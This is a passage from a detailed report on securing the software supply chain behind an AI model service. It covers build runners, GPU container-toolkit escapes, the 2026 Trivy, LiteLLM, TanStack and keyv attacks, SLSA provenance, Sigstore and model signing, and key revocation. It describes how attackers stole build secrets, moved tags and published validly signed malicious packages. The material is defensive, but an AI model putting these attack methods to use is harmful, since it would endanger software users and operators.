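| Huang and colleagues | None, because the method scores safeguards | All eight, though policy configuration only in part | None |

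The rollback target gets the least attention. The lists that mention it treat it only as a way to recover from a failure, so a company relying on these lists could easily forget that someone might tamper with it.

Huang and colleagues go beyond a list and calculate how feasible each attack is. An assessor inspects files and settings and scores up to 62 controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). For rollback, a manual procedure scores 1 and an automated, tested one scores 3. The method then works out the strength of each remedy that ATLAS recommends. Some controls are mandatory for a remedy, while others can stand in for each other:

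remedy strength = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest interchangeable control)

If any essential remedy has a strength of 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility score, however good the other remedies are.

The researchers tried this on five open-source AI projects, using the 15 controls they could assess from public files. They calculated what would happen if every project scored full marks on up to eight of these controls, including version pinning, signed releases and rollback. For KServe, which serves models on Kubernetes, the number of attack techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9, out of 54. The number at the highest level stayed at 19, because those techniques depended on essential controls that were still missing. The researchers also added an automatic list of software components and a code scanner to copies of KServe and vLLM, another model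 server. One technique became less feasible in each project.

These results support fixing the items at the top of the ranking before making general improvements. However, the scores probably exaggerate the projects' weaknesses, because public files reveal little about an organisation's internal controls and the method treats missing evidence as a missing control. The scores also depend on judgement. Two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29.

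The choice between "all of these" and "any of these" affects the results even more. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all 54 techniques received the highest feasibility score in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. A company that draws its own diagram makes the same choice at every check and should test what the system actually requires.

The formulas also don't account for one person being able to switch off several controls. A pipeline could get full marks for version pinning, signed releases and rollback even if a single owner account could disable all three.

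## Build systems and container images

The build runner came first in the example company's ranking because everything that goes into a release passes through it. For each job, the runner downloads the source code, a base image and the packages the software depends on. It then runs compilers, tests and scanners, and assembles the container image. Some of these steps need secrets, for instance to read a private repository or to test the software against a cloud service. Many runners also have permission to publish the finished image.

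In March 2026, LiteLLM's security-testing job could access more than 230 secrets, according to Boost Security. A job that looks for flaws in code needs hardly any of these. They included credentials for publishing to PyPI and Docker Hub, GitHub tokens, cloud keys, and keys to every model provider that LiteLLM works with.

### Four ways into a build

An attacker can go through a dependency or base image, a tool that the build runs, the build instructions, or the runner itself.

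An attacker who changes a dependency puts malicious code into the build. On 17 June 2026, an attacker republished 141 packages belonging to Mastra, an open-source framework for AI agents, in about 45 minutes. Makari reports in *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* that each package gained one new dependency, a malicious clone of a popular date library. Developers who installed Mastra received the clone without choosing it. A malicious change to a base image likewise reaches every image built on it.

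A compromised tool, such as a scanner, can steal the build's secrets even if none of its code ends up in the product.

Build instructions determine which source the runner uses, which commands it runs and which secrets it can read. In October, the attacker made LiteLLM's release process build from a lookalike repository. Altered instructions can also leak secrets without changing the product. In August 2026, a worm, a program that copies itself between victims, spread through JavaScript packages. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) describes how it could use a stolen GitHub token to add a build job, disguised as code analysis, to a victim's repository. The job wrote the secrets it could read to a file. The worm then downloaded the file and deleted the branch and the record of the run, although traces may remain in the audit log.

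An attacker who controls the build runner can alter files after the runner fetches them and before the release system signs the result. The SolarWinds attackers did this, and a review of the source code would not have exposed them. If the company reuses one runner for many jobs, malicious code from one job can also remain there when the next job runs.

### Graphics software and the host

A container image that serves a language model contains libraries for graphics processors (GPUs), an inference server that loads the weights and answers requests, and often hundreds of Python packages. Even a small risk per package adds up. If an image has 200 packages and each independently has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one malicious release that year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

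GPU support also creates a risk for the host, the machine that runs the container. On NVIDIA hardware, containers usually get access to the host's GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges while a container is starting, so a flaw in it can let a malicious image break out of its container.

Researchers found such a flaw, nicknamed NVIDIAScape, in 2025. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit mishandled hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed points in a container's life. An attacker could use this to escape the container and potentially gain root access (full control) on the host. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8.

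Attackers could compromise a host even if it was not reachable from the internet. According to Dataconomy's *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (2025), NVIDIA warned that attackers could deliver a malicious image through a compromised supplier or by tricking someone into running it. It advised operators to update shared GPU machines and those running public images first, and said anyone who couldn't update at once could disable the affected hook as a workaround. On a shared machine, root access could expose other customers' weights, prompts and credentials. The security firm Wiz had already found another container escape in the same toolkit in 2024.

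A newer flaw, CVE-2026-24260, became public on 1 July 2026. It is a race condition in which an attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says this might let an attacker run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. The published descriptions do not say whether the attacker reaches the host, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10, on the assumption that the harm can extend beyond the toolkit.

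OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) found no reports of attackers using the flaw as of 13 November 2026. It lists no fixed version, but Red Hat ships a fix in version 1.19.1, so a company that checks only OffSeq's entry could conclude that it has to wait for one.

A scan of the container image will not find an outdated toolkit, because the toolkit is installed on the host. The example company therefore has to record the toolkit version on every GPU machine, including any build runners that test images on GPUs.

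### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

The March attack on LiteLLM was part of a series of attacks that started with Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner. Akamai (2026) traces the series to a misconfigured GitHub workflow, from which the attackers stole an access token about three weeks before the main attack. This type of workflow can run with a project's own credentials when a stranger proposes a change.

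Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, according to its own report, *Trivy supply chain attack*. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* reports that the replacement took a few days and that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. An attacker with a still-valid token could have copied the new secrets as Aqua created them. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* (2026) says the attackers very likely reused the stolen token itself.

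The trivy-action component runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, moved 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious commits (Boost Security counts 75 of 76). They did the same to all seven tags of a second component, setup-trivy, and used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

Git tags, like container tags, can be moved to point to different code. After attackers moved the trivy-action tags, a workflow that referenced the old 0.18.0 release ran malicious code even though nobody had edited the workflow. Workflows that referenced the original commit by its hash kept running the original code. VPN Central's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets* puts the exposure at about twelve hours for trivy-action and a little over three hours for the malicious version of Trivy.

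The attackers used stolen credentials to reach more projects. Akamai lists malicious updates to the security company Checkmarx's scanning tools on 23 March, to LiteLLM on 24 March, and to the Python package of Telnyx, a communications platform, on 27 March. The whole sequence took eight days.

At LiteLLM, the attackers bypassed the release pipeline and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the first at 10:39 UTC. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub, so a user could have noticed the problem by comparing the two sites.

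Pinned dependencies kept malicious packages out of LiteLLM's official container image, but they could not prevent attackers from replacing the image itself. The build job with the 230 secrets also held the password for LiteLLM's Docker Hub account, and attackers who obtained that password could have done so.

It is still unclear how the attackers got LiteLLM's credentials. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), believe that a compromised Trivy read the credentials during a security scan. They blame an unpinned version of Trivy, a build environment shared by every step, and publishing credentials stored there as permanent secrets.

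Boost Security found evidence against part of this account. LiteLLM's build job installed Trivy from Aqua's repository of Linux packages, and every run Boost sampled between 19 and 24 March had received the clean version 0.69.3. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use trivy-action either. Boost still treats Trivy as its working hypothesis, but thinks a developer or another job most likely downloaded the malicious version from GitHub or ran Trivy's container image. Boost did not see every run. LiteLLM had asked Google's Mandiant team to confirm the source.

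Pinning Trivy or keeping publishing credentials out of the build job could have stopped the attack if the malicious scanner ran in that job, but not if it ran on a developer's laptop. Short-lived publishing credentials look useful in both cases, because there would have been no permanent PyPI password to steal.

### What the SLSA levels promise

A company that downloads a package can use provenance to check where it came from. The company first decides what it expects, for example that the package comes from a particular repository and that a particular GitHub workflow built it. It then compares each new version's provenance with those expectations. Checking only that provenance exists and has a valid signature is not enough, because an attacker's own repository can also produce validly signed provenance.

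The current version of SLSA, 1.2, defines a Build track and a Source track. The Build track has four levels, introduced in version 1.0. The last column gives an example of an attack that can still succeed.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None | Anyone can swap or alter the package |
| Build L1 | Provenance shows how the package was built | Against mistakes | An attacker forges the provenance |
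| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build | Malicious code interferes during the build |
| Build L3 | The build platform is hardened | Against tampering during the build | The source or a dependency is already malicious |

The Source track covers how a version of the source code was created. The repository's owner decides what process a change must follow, such as review by a second person, and consumers can check attestations that the change followed that process.

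SLSA's *Tracks*, a working draft, also proposes a track for dependencies. At the first level, a company records which dependencies it takes in. At the second, every dependency must come through a controlled route that checks its identity. At the third, nobody can bypass that route, and a malicious dependency cannot falsify the records about itself or others. The draft names Shai-Hulud, a family of worms on npm (the main public registry for JavaScript packages), as the threat it is meant to address.

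### Valid provenance on malicious packages

Shai-Hulud worms have got around provenance in two ways, the first of which was to take over the build. Within six minutes on 11 May 2026, a worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for web developers. VentureBeat reports that all 84 versions carried valid Build L3 provenance. TanStack used trusted publishing and signed provenance, and every maintainer had two-factor authentication. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, the attackers did not need a stolen credential to get in.

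Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* reports that once the worm was inside the runner, it took an identity token from the runner's memory and exchanged it for a signing certificate. This raises doubts about the L3 label, which is supposed to mean that build steps cannot access signing credentials.

In August, the attackers changed the source code rather than the build. They took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript storage library with about 154 million weekly downloads. Datadog Security Labs dates the first malicious commit to 09:02 UTC on 4 August. At 09:08, someone posted a comment from the same account warning people not to publish until someone had investigated. Datadog does not say who wrote the comment, and the release went ahead despite it.

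By 09:18 the malicious code was on the main branch, with no record of a merged pull request. At about 09:24 the account deleted a test that ran the malware directly but left the malware in place. The project's normal release workflow then built the code, and version 6.0.0 appeared on npm at 09:35, 32 minutes after the first commit. Its provenance correctly identified the repository, commit and workflow. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, notes that provenance "attests build integrity, not source integrity".

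Ten related packages followed within an hour, also with valid provenance. The worm then spread mainly through stolen publishing tokens, typically without provenance, according to *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026), a first-hand analysis from the security firm Endor Labs. By that evening Endor Labs had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages. Aikido, another security firm, later counted at least 1,381 versions of 868 packages, but *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) found no complete public list to check that count against.

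A rule that rejects packages without provenance would therefore have blocked most of the affected packages, at least where the genuine releases normally carried it. It would not have blocked the first eleven, which had roughly 515 million weekly downloads and so accounted for nearly all of the exposure. Requiring evidence that a second person had reviewed the source might have stopped those too, if the hijacked account could not turn the requirement off.

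Build runners helped the worm to spread. It ran as soon as npm installed an infected package, before any program used the package, and searched the machine for credentials. If it found a suitable publishing token, it added itself to the packages that the token could change, raised their version numbers and published them. Many victims had never heard of keyv. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, it commonly reached them through ESLint, a widely used tool that checks JavaScript code. ESLint depends on file-entry-cache, which depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv.

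### Which controls close which way in

The table compares six controls. "Limits" means that the attack can still happen but the attacker gains less from it.

| Control | Changed dependency or base image | Compromised tool | Altered build instructions | Compromised runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by digest | Closes, if the pinned bytes are clean | Closes, if the pinned bytes are clean | No effect | No effect |
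| Isolated builders without publishing rights | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Delayed adoption of new versions | Closes, if someone finds the malware in time | Closes, if someone finds the malware in time | No effect | No effect |
| Comparing provenance with expectations | Only for packages that carry it | Only for tools that carry it | Closes, if the source or workflow differs from the expected one | No effect if the attacker can sign as the runner |
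| Reproducible builds | No effect if both builds use it | Closes, if the second builder does not use the tool | Closes, if the second builder uses the original instructions | Closes, if the second runner is clean |

The right way to pin a dependency depends on the type of artifact. An exact version number is usually enough for PyPI, which does not let anyone replace a published file, but container images need a digest and GitHub components need a commit hash. Indirect dependencies also need pins, because a project that pins only ESLint can still receive a new version of keyv. If someone changes the bytes behind a digest, the download fails the check and the build should stop. The build still succeeds when an engineer or an automatic update moves the pin to a malicious version, and the only visible sign is a changed line in a file.

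The main drawback of pinning is that fixes no longer arrive automatically. Someone has to update the pins regularly and read what changed, which is tedious for an image with hundreds of packages.

Isolation means giving each job its own environment and only the secrets it needs. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. A compromised scanner could then read the code but not publish a release. Isolation helps protect credentials, but a malicious dependency would still end up in the image.

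With isolation, one job builds the image and hands it to another to publish. The publishing job should check the image's digest, because an attacker could swap the file between the two jobs. Signs of a leak may include a scanning job connecting to an unfamiliar address or a published version with no matching release run.

The separation has to cover new branches as well. LiteLLM deleted about 6,000 old branches after March to reduce opportunities for abuse, but in October the attacker created new ones.

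Short-lived credentials expire soon after the job that needs them. Telnyx adopted trusted publishing for this reason after its own March incident. A token that expired within minutes would have been useless to the attackers who kept Trivy's for three weeks. Short-lived credentials do not help against malware that acts while the job is running, as the TanStack worm did. Such an attack is hard to spot because the malicious release comes from the project's genuine workflow. The drawbacks of these credentials are modest, although releases stop when the service that issues the tokens is down.

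Delayed adoption relies on other people finding the malware first. PyPI removed LiteLLM's malicious versions after about 40 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October, so a company that waited 24 hours before installing new versions would have avoided both. The delay does not work against moved tags. For example, trivy-action 0.18.0 looked like an old, established release when it became malicious. The delay also does not work against malware that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period, and nothing in the build will show that the wait was too short.

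Any delay on installing new versions needs an exception for security fixes. A 30-day delay on NVIDIA Container Toolkit updates would have left a company's GPU machines open to NVIDIAScape for a month after the fix came out. Whoever grants exceptions should check that the fix is real, since an attacker can label a malicious version as urgent.

Turning off JavaScript installation scripts on build runners would have blocked the August worm's main way of starting. Both Raj and SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary by a security vendor's marketing chief, recommend this setting. Some packages need these scripts to compile parts of themselves, so the company has to allow scripts for those packages individually. The setting would not have stopped LiteLLM 1.82.8, which ran when Python started.

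A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and instructions gets identical bytes. A second, independent runner can then build each release and compare digests. In the Trivy 0.69.4 attack, the attackers added their malicious source code only while the release job was running and never committed it to the repository. Homebrew, a package manager that compiles its own copy of Trivy, therefore produced a clean program from the same commit. Comparing the two builds would have exposed the difference. The same check would have missed the keyv malware, because both builds would have contained it.

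Simpler comparisons are useful too. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier Python packages and 20 container images with the commits they came from and reported that all of them matched.

Full reproducibility takes more work. Timestamps, file order and small differences between compiler versions change the digest, so at first most mismatches will be harmless, and engineers may learn to ignore them. If both runners use the same compromised compiler, the digests will match and the check will miss the compromise. The example company could make its own serving code reproducible, but it cannot rebuild GPU libraries that the vendor supplies only in compiled form. For those, it can pin the digest and check the vendor's signature.

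## Signing keys

A vendor's signature on a GPU library is useful only if the vendor controls its signing key and the company checks the signature against the right key. The same applies to the company's signatures on its own releases.

### Three ways signing can fail

An attacker can copy the private key, get the company's own systems to sign with it, or make the verifier (the program that checks signatures) trust a different key.

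| Failure | What the attacker can do | How long it lasts | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied key | Sign any file on any machine | Until every verifier stops trusting the key | A signed file turns up that matches no release; the company's own logs show nothing |
| Misused key | Get files signed through the company's systems | New signatures stop when the company cuts off access, but existing ones stay valid | The signing log contains requests that match no planned release |
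| Substituted trust | Sign with the attacker's own key and have the affected verifiers accept it | Until someone corrects those verifiers | The verifier's list of keys changes; the genuine key's records look normal |

If an attacker copied a signing key, the company has to replace it. If the attacker used the key without copying it, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, the urgent tasks are to cut off the attacker's access and block the malicious files by digest. If a verifier accepts signatures made with the attacker's own key, replacing the company's key doesn't help.

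An attacker may be able to replace the certificate used to check a model's signature, a risk that is easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers of its NGC catalogue to download the model, signature and certificate from NGC. An attacker who controlled NGC's servers could replace all three with a matching set, and the check would succeed. To prevent this, a customer can download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep a copy for later checks. The program that checks the signature also needs protection, and NVIDIA recommends checking its hash at installation.

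### A long-lived key in a hardware module

A hardware security module is a device that generates a private key and uses it without exporting it. Suppose the company with the customer assistant keeps its release key in one. To sign a new container image, the release job computes the image's digest, logs in to the module and sends it the digest. The module checks that the job's account may use the key, computes the signature and returns it. The job then stores the signature next to the image. At deployment, the admission check verifies the signature with the public key in the cluster's policy.

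The module makes the key very hard to copy, but it cannot check whether a signing request is legitimate. It receives only a digest, typically 32 bytes, which doesn't show whether the image is malicious. Anyone who steals the release job's login can have an image signed.

The company can limit misuse by keeping this login away from build and test jobs and by requiring a person to approve each signature. It should also compare the module's log with its own list of releases and investigate any signature without a matching release. This check is useful only if the account that requests signatures can't edit the log.

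### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Sigstore is an open-source project that replaces the long-lived key with one that exists for a few minutes. People call this keyless signing, although it still uses a key. When a build job signs a release, it works like this:

1. The job asks its build platform, such as GitHub, for an identity token that names the repository and workflow it belongs to.
2. The signing program generates a new key pair.
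3. The program sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, usually valid for ten minutes, that links the key to the identity.
4. The program signs the artifact's digest and discards the private key.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log, which returns proof that it recorded them and when.
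6. Later, a verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the log's proof. It also compares the identity in the certificate, and the provider that vouched for it, with the ones it expects.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone verifies the artifact. Verification still works because the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

As with provenance, verifiers must compare the signer's identity with the one they expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a policy in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that refuses a release if its evidence is weaker than an earlier release's. The policy checks the kind of evidence, but not whose it is. It flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from reconstructed attacks with stolen credentials. The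 attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence, in most cases provenance from their own repository.

Checking the identity too strictly causes false alarms. The certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag the job ran from, so a project that signs each release from a new tag has a new full identity each time. Santos-Grueiro examined 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases and found that a rule requiring the same full identity raised an alert for 75.8% of them. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%. He suggests fixing the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch only for projects that sign from maintenance branches.

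Keyless signing leaves attackers almost nothing to copy, but an attacker inside the expected workflow can still sign under that workflow's identity, as the TanStack worm did. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

### One-time keys outside the build

In ordinary keyless signing, the build machine generates the temporary key. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, August 2026) describes a design for container images that moves this step to a separate signing service. The build machine sends the image's digest and an access token. The service creates a key, gets a short-lived certificate in the user's name, signs the digest, destroys the key and records the signature in a transparency log.

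The cluster admits the image only if it passes four checks:

- The signature matches the image's digest.
- A trusted authority issued the certificate to an authorized user.
- The log's proof is valid.
- The log recorded the signature during the certificate's lifetime.

The researchers argue that the service is easier to isolate and protect than many build machines, and that the company can cut off a compromised pipeline in one place. But the build machine still holds an access token that an attacker could steal. The researchers acknowledge that if an attacker compromises an authorized identity, a malicious image may pass all four checks at first. The company then depends on a monitor that reads the log and compares new entries with its own records.

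A monitor that runs once an hour may take up to an hour to find a malicious entry after it appears in the log. Someone must then recognize the problem and block the image. The researchers suggest that the cluster admit an image only after its entry has been in the log for a set time. With an hourly monitor and 45 minutes for a person to respond, that wait would need to be at least an hour and 45 minutes. It would also delay urgent security fixes.

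The researchers built a prototype for GitHub and GitLab, but they evaluated security only by reasoning through three kinds of attack. They assume that the signing service identifies users correctly and destroys its keys. If that assumption fails, a single compromised service could sign as any user.

### Signing a model directory

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers them all with one signature. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group that also hosts Sigstore.

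The signing program lists the path and hash of each file in the model directory. It then signs the list and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, an envelope holds the list and its signature, and an outer bundle adds verification material such as a certificate. The signer can use a long-lived key, a company certificate or keyless signing.

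According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the description of the format's reference software, the verifier checks the signature on the list, then rehashes every file and compares the results with the list. If the chat template is a separate file in the signed directory, altering it makes the check fail even though the weights are intact. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how the company also uses the format for agent skills, which are directories of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

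The signature covers only the exact files on the list, but many people run a converted copy of a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, about four instead of sixteen, for example, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes the bytes, so the original signature no longer covers the file. Someone other than the original developer often does the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that signing the quantized file doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file just as easily.

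A better test is to repeat the conversion and compare digests, but these can differ even without tampering. Quantization searches for the scale that best fits each small block of weights. Some builds of the conversion software round once where others round twice, which can change the scale and therefore the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai converted one model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine and got different files in three of four formats. A single compiler setting made all four formats match, with a negligible effect on quality in their test.

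Liu and Tsai also examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in the GGUF format. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded all the details their test required, including how the conversion software was built. They still reproduced seven of eight files exactly in four repositories they studied closely, after working out the missing settings. If the example company quantizes its own model, it should record these settings and sign the converted files as well as the originals.

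### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NVIDIA also signs all its container images there. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped to write the model-signing format, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it. Comparable figures for model hubs are hard to find, but there are good counts for ordinary software:

| Where | What researchers counted | Share signed |
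|---|---|---|
| npm | Packages with a keyless signature on at least one release | 43% |
| PyPI | Packages with a keyless signature on at least one release | 40% |
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Packages with a conventional PGP signature, which the registry requires | 99% |
| Maven Central | Releases with a keyless signature | 0.1% |
| RubyGems (Ruby packages) | Releases with a keyless signature | 5.9% |
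| Public source code | Commits with any signature | 17.6% |

The package figures come from Santos-Grueiro, who sampled packages that release regularly, so the shares among all packages are probably lower. The commit figure comes from *Claimed or Attested?* (2026), which counted signatures on 5.87 billion commits. Almost 99% of the signed commits used PGP, an older system of long-lived keys, and 0.02% used Sigstore or similar certificates.

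Far less is known about how many users verify signatures. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's policy, which is off by default. The policy blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

Model servers rarely check signatures automatically. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says its serving software automatically compares checksums, which catches damaged downloads, but leaves signature verification to the customer. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes signature checks during model downloads as still manual. A Kubernetes add-on can verify model signatures, but only for workloads labelled for checking.

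The time hashing takes is now a weaker reason to skip it. Kliukovkin found that a 140 GB download, the size of the example company's model, took about 37 minutes, and hashing the data as it arrived added no measurable time. Hashing it afterwards extended the total to 57 minutes because the machine had to read everything from disk again. For models already on disk, Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the GPU, which made it up to 269 times faster than on a CPU.

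Automatic checks have to fail closed. If the server accepts a model whose signature is missing, an attacker who controls the storage can bypass the check by deleting the signature. The check should also require the expected model name and version, because an older model from the same signer has a valid signature too.

Some companies rely on the registry's login controls instead of signatures. That protection ends when a file leaves the registry. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) notes that a signature remains useful on mirrors and on networks cut off from the internet.

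### Dividing the power to sign

A company can require signatures from several keys for one release. In a 2-of-3 scheme, three people each hold a key, and the verifier accepts a release only if it has valid signatures from any two of them. In threshold cryptography, each person instead holds a share of one private key, and any two can produce a single ordinary signature without assembling the full key.

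Suppose each of three keys has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least two is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

A single key would have a 2% risk. Requiring both of two keys would be safer than 2-of-3, with a 0.04% risk, but losing either key would stop releases. With 2-of-3, the company can lose one key and keep releasing.

The signers have to check the release independently. If both sign whatever digest the build platform shows them, an attacker who controls the platform needs neither key. One signer could instead compare the digest with that of a second build.

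The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software update systems, divides keys by role:

- The root key signs the list of keys trusted for every role. Its holders normally keep it offline and can require several signatures.
- The targets key signs the list of files that users may install, with their hashes.
- The snapshot key signs the current versions of these lists, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
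- The timestamp key frequently signs a short statement of which snapshot is current.

The timestamp key has to be available all the time, so it is the easiest to steal. A thief could use it to hide new updates for a while but couldn't approve a malicious file. An attacker would normally need the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to send users a new malicious file. If any of these keys is stolen, the root key's holders can replace it by signing a new list of keys.

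Both methods fail if one administrator can use every key. If all three release keys are in one cloud account, an attacker who takes over its administrator's login can produce two valid signatures, or all the signatures TUF requires. If the chance of that is 2%, the total risk in the 2-of-3 example rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. The company needs to keep the keys in separate accounts with different administrators, and nobody should be able to reset the logins for enough keys to sign a release alone.

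### Microsoft in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026

Microsoft disclosed in July 2023 that a group based in China had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group used the key to forge tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for organisations' accounts too.

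OpenAI had two exposures in 2026. On 31 March, an attacker published malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that a build job for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of them. The job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two Codex programs. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although it concluded that the malware had probably not stolen it, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate.

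OpenAI blamed the job's use of a movable tag instead of a commit hash to refer to a component, and the lack of a minimum age for new packages. It began introducing stronger controls, but they had not reached every computer when the TanStack worm struck in May. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the worm infected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories the employees could access. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android.

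OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates in either case, but both incidents exposed signing material unnecessarily. A signing job shouldn't run newly downloaded packages, and a repository that employees copy to their laptops is a poor place to keep a certificate. If the keys had been in a hardware module, malware on those machines might still have requested signatures, but it could not have copied the keys.

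### Revocation and earlier signatures

Revoking a key means getting verifiers to stop trusting it. This is slow because each verifier may have its own copy of the public key, and some are offline or belong to customers. Revocation can also block genuine software that people still use.

OpenAI waited until 8 May to fully revoke the certificate exposed on 31 March. Immediate revocation could have stopped users from installing its existing Mac apps or opening them for the first time. Before revoking the certificate, OpenAI relied on notarization, Apple's check on an app before macOS will open it by default. It arranged for Apple to refuse new notarizations with the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake app, but macOS would have blocked the app unless the user overrode the warning. After the May exposure, OpenAI gave Mac users until 12 June to update again.

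OpenAI also compared Apple's notarization records, which covered every notarized app, with its own releases and found nothing unexpected. No such list exists if a thief can sign software privately and users will accept it without notarization.

After a signing key is stolen, the credibility of an earlier signature depends on when it was made and who can prove it. Suppose the company discovers on 20 September that someone has copied its key, and knows that the key was safe until 1 September. A signature that an independent log recorded on 15 August is still credible, but one recorded on 10 September is doubtful unless the company can match its digest to a genuine release. A date supplied by the signer proves nothing, because a thief can set it to any day. Without an independent timestamp or an earlier record of the digest, every signature made with the key is in doubt.

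If an attacker misused the key without stealing it, the company can use a complete signing log to separate the genuine signatures from the malicious ones, then reject the malicious digests without discarding all its earlier releases.

With keyless signing, the temporary key no longer exists, but a malicious signature still passes verification after the certificate expires. Fotiou and colleagues recommend removing the compromised identity from the list of authorized signers and blocking the malicious digests. Removing the identity may also block genuine releases it signed earlier, so the company has to either sign those again under a new identity or accept the old identity only for signatures logged before a certain date.

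When the example company replaces its own release key, it should first add the new public key to its verifiers and then re-sign the images it still needs, including its rollback target. Before re-signing each image, it must compare the digest with a record from before the compromise, because otherwise it might sign the attacker's image with the trusted new key. It should remove the old key last, because removing it earlier would block its own software. If an attacker is already using the old key, the company may have to remove it at once and accept an interruption to new deployments.

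## Identity providers and release approvals

A hardware module that holds a release key will sign for anyone who can log in as the release job. Account permissions similarly determine who can merge code in the source repository, push to the container registry, approve releases, and delete from the evidence store. All of these controls rely on the identity provider to establish who is making a request. Keyless signing also depends on the provider, because the certificate records whatever identity the provider reports.

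An attacker can get past this check in three ways, and each needs a different response:

- If the attacker compromises the provider, they can create valid tokens for any account. The company has to replace the provider's signing key and treat every recent login as doubtful.
- If the attacker steals a token, they have one account's access until the token expires or someone revokes it.
- If somebody has written the wrong rule about which tokens to accept, the attacker can log in with a genuine token of their own. Revoking tokens doesn't help, because the provider will issue another. Someone has to correct the rule.

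### How a build job logs in

A build job can't type in a code from a phone, so companies used to give it a stored password or a long-lived token. OpenID Connect, a common login standard, replaces these with a new token for each job. Suppose the company with the customer assistant also publishes a small JavaScript client on npm, from a GitHub repository called "acme/chat-client". A release then works like this:

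1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub issues one only if the workflow file gives the job permission to request it.
2. GitHub puts a set of claims in the token, including the repository, the branch, the workflow file, the service the token is meant for and the time it expires. GitHub then signs the token.
3. The job sends the token to npm.
4. npm checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient.
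5. npm compares the other claims with a rule that the package's maintainer entered earlier.
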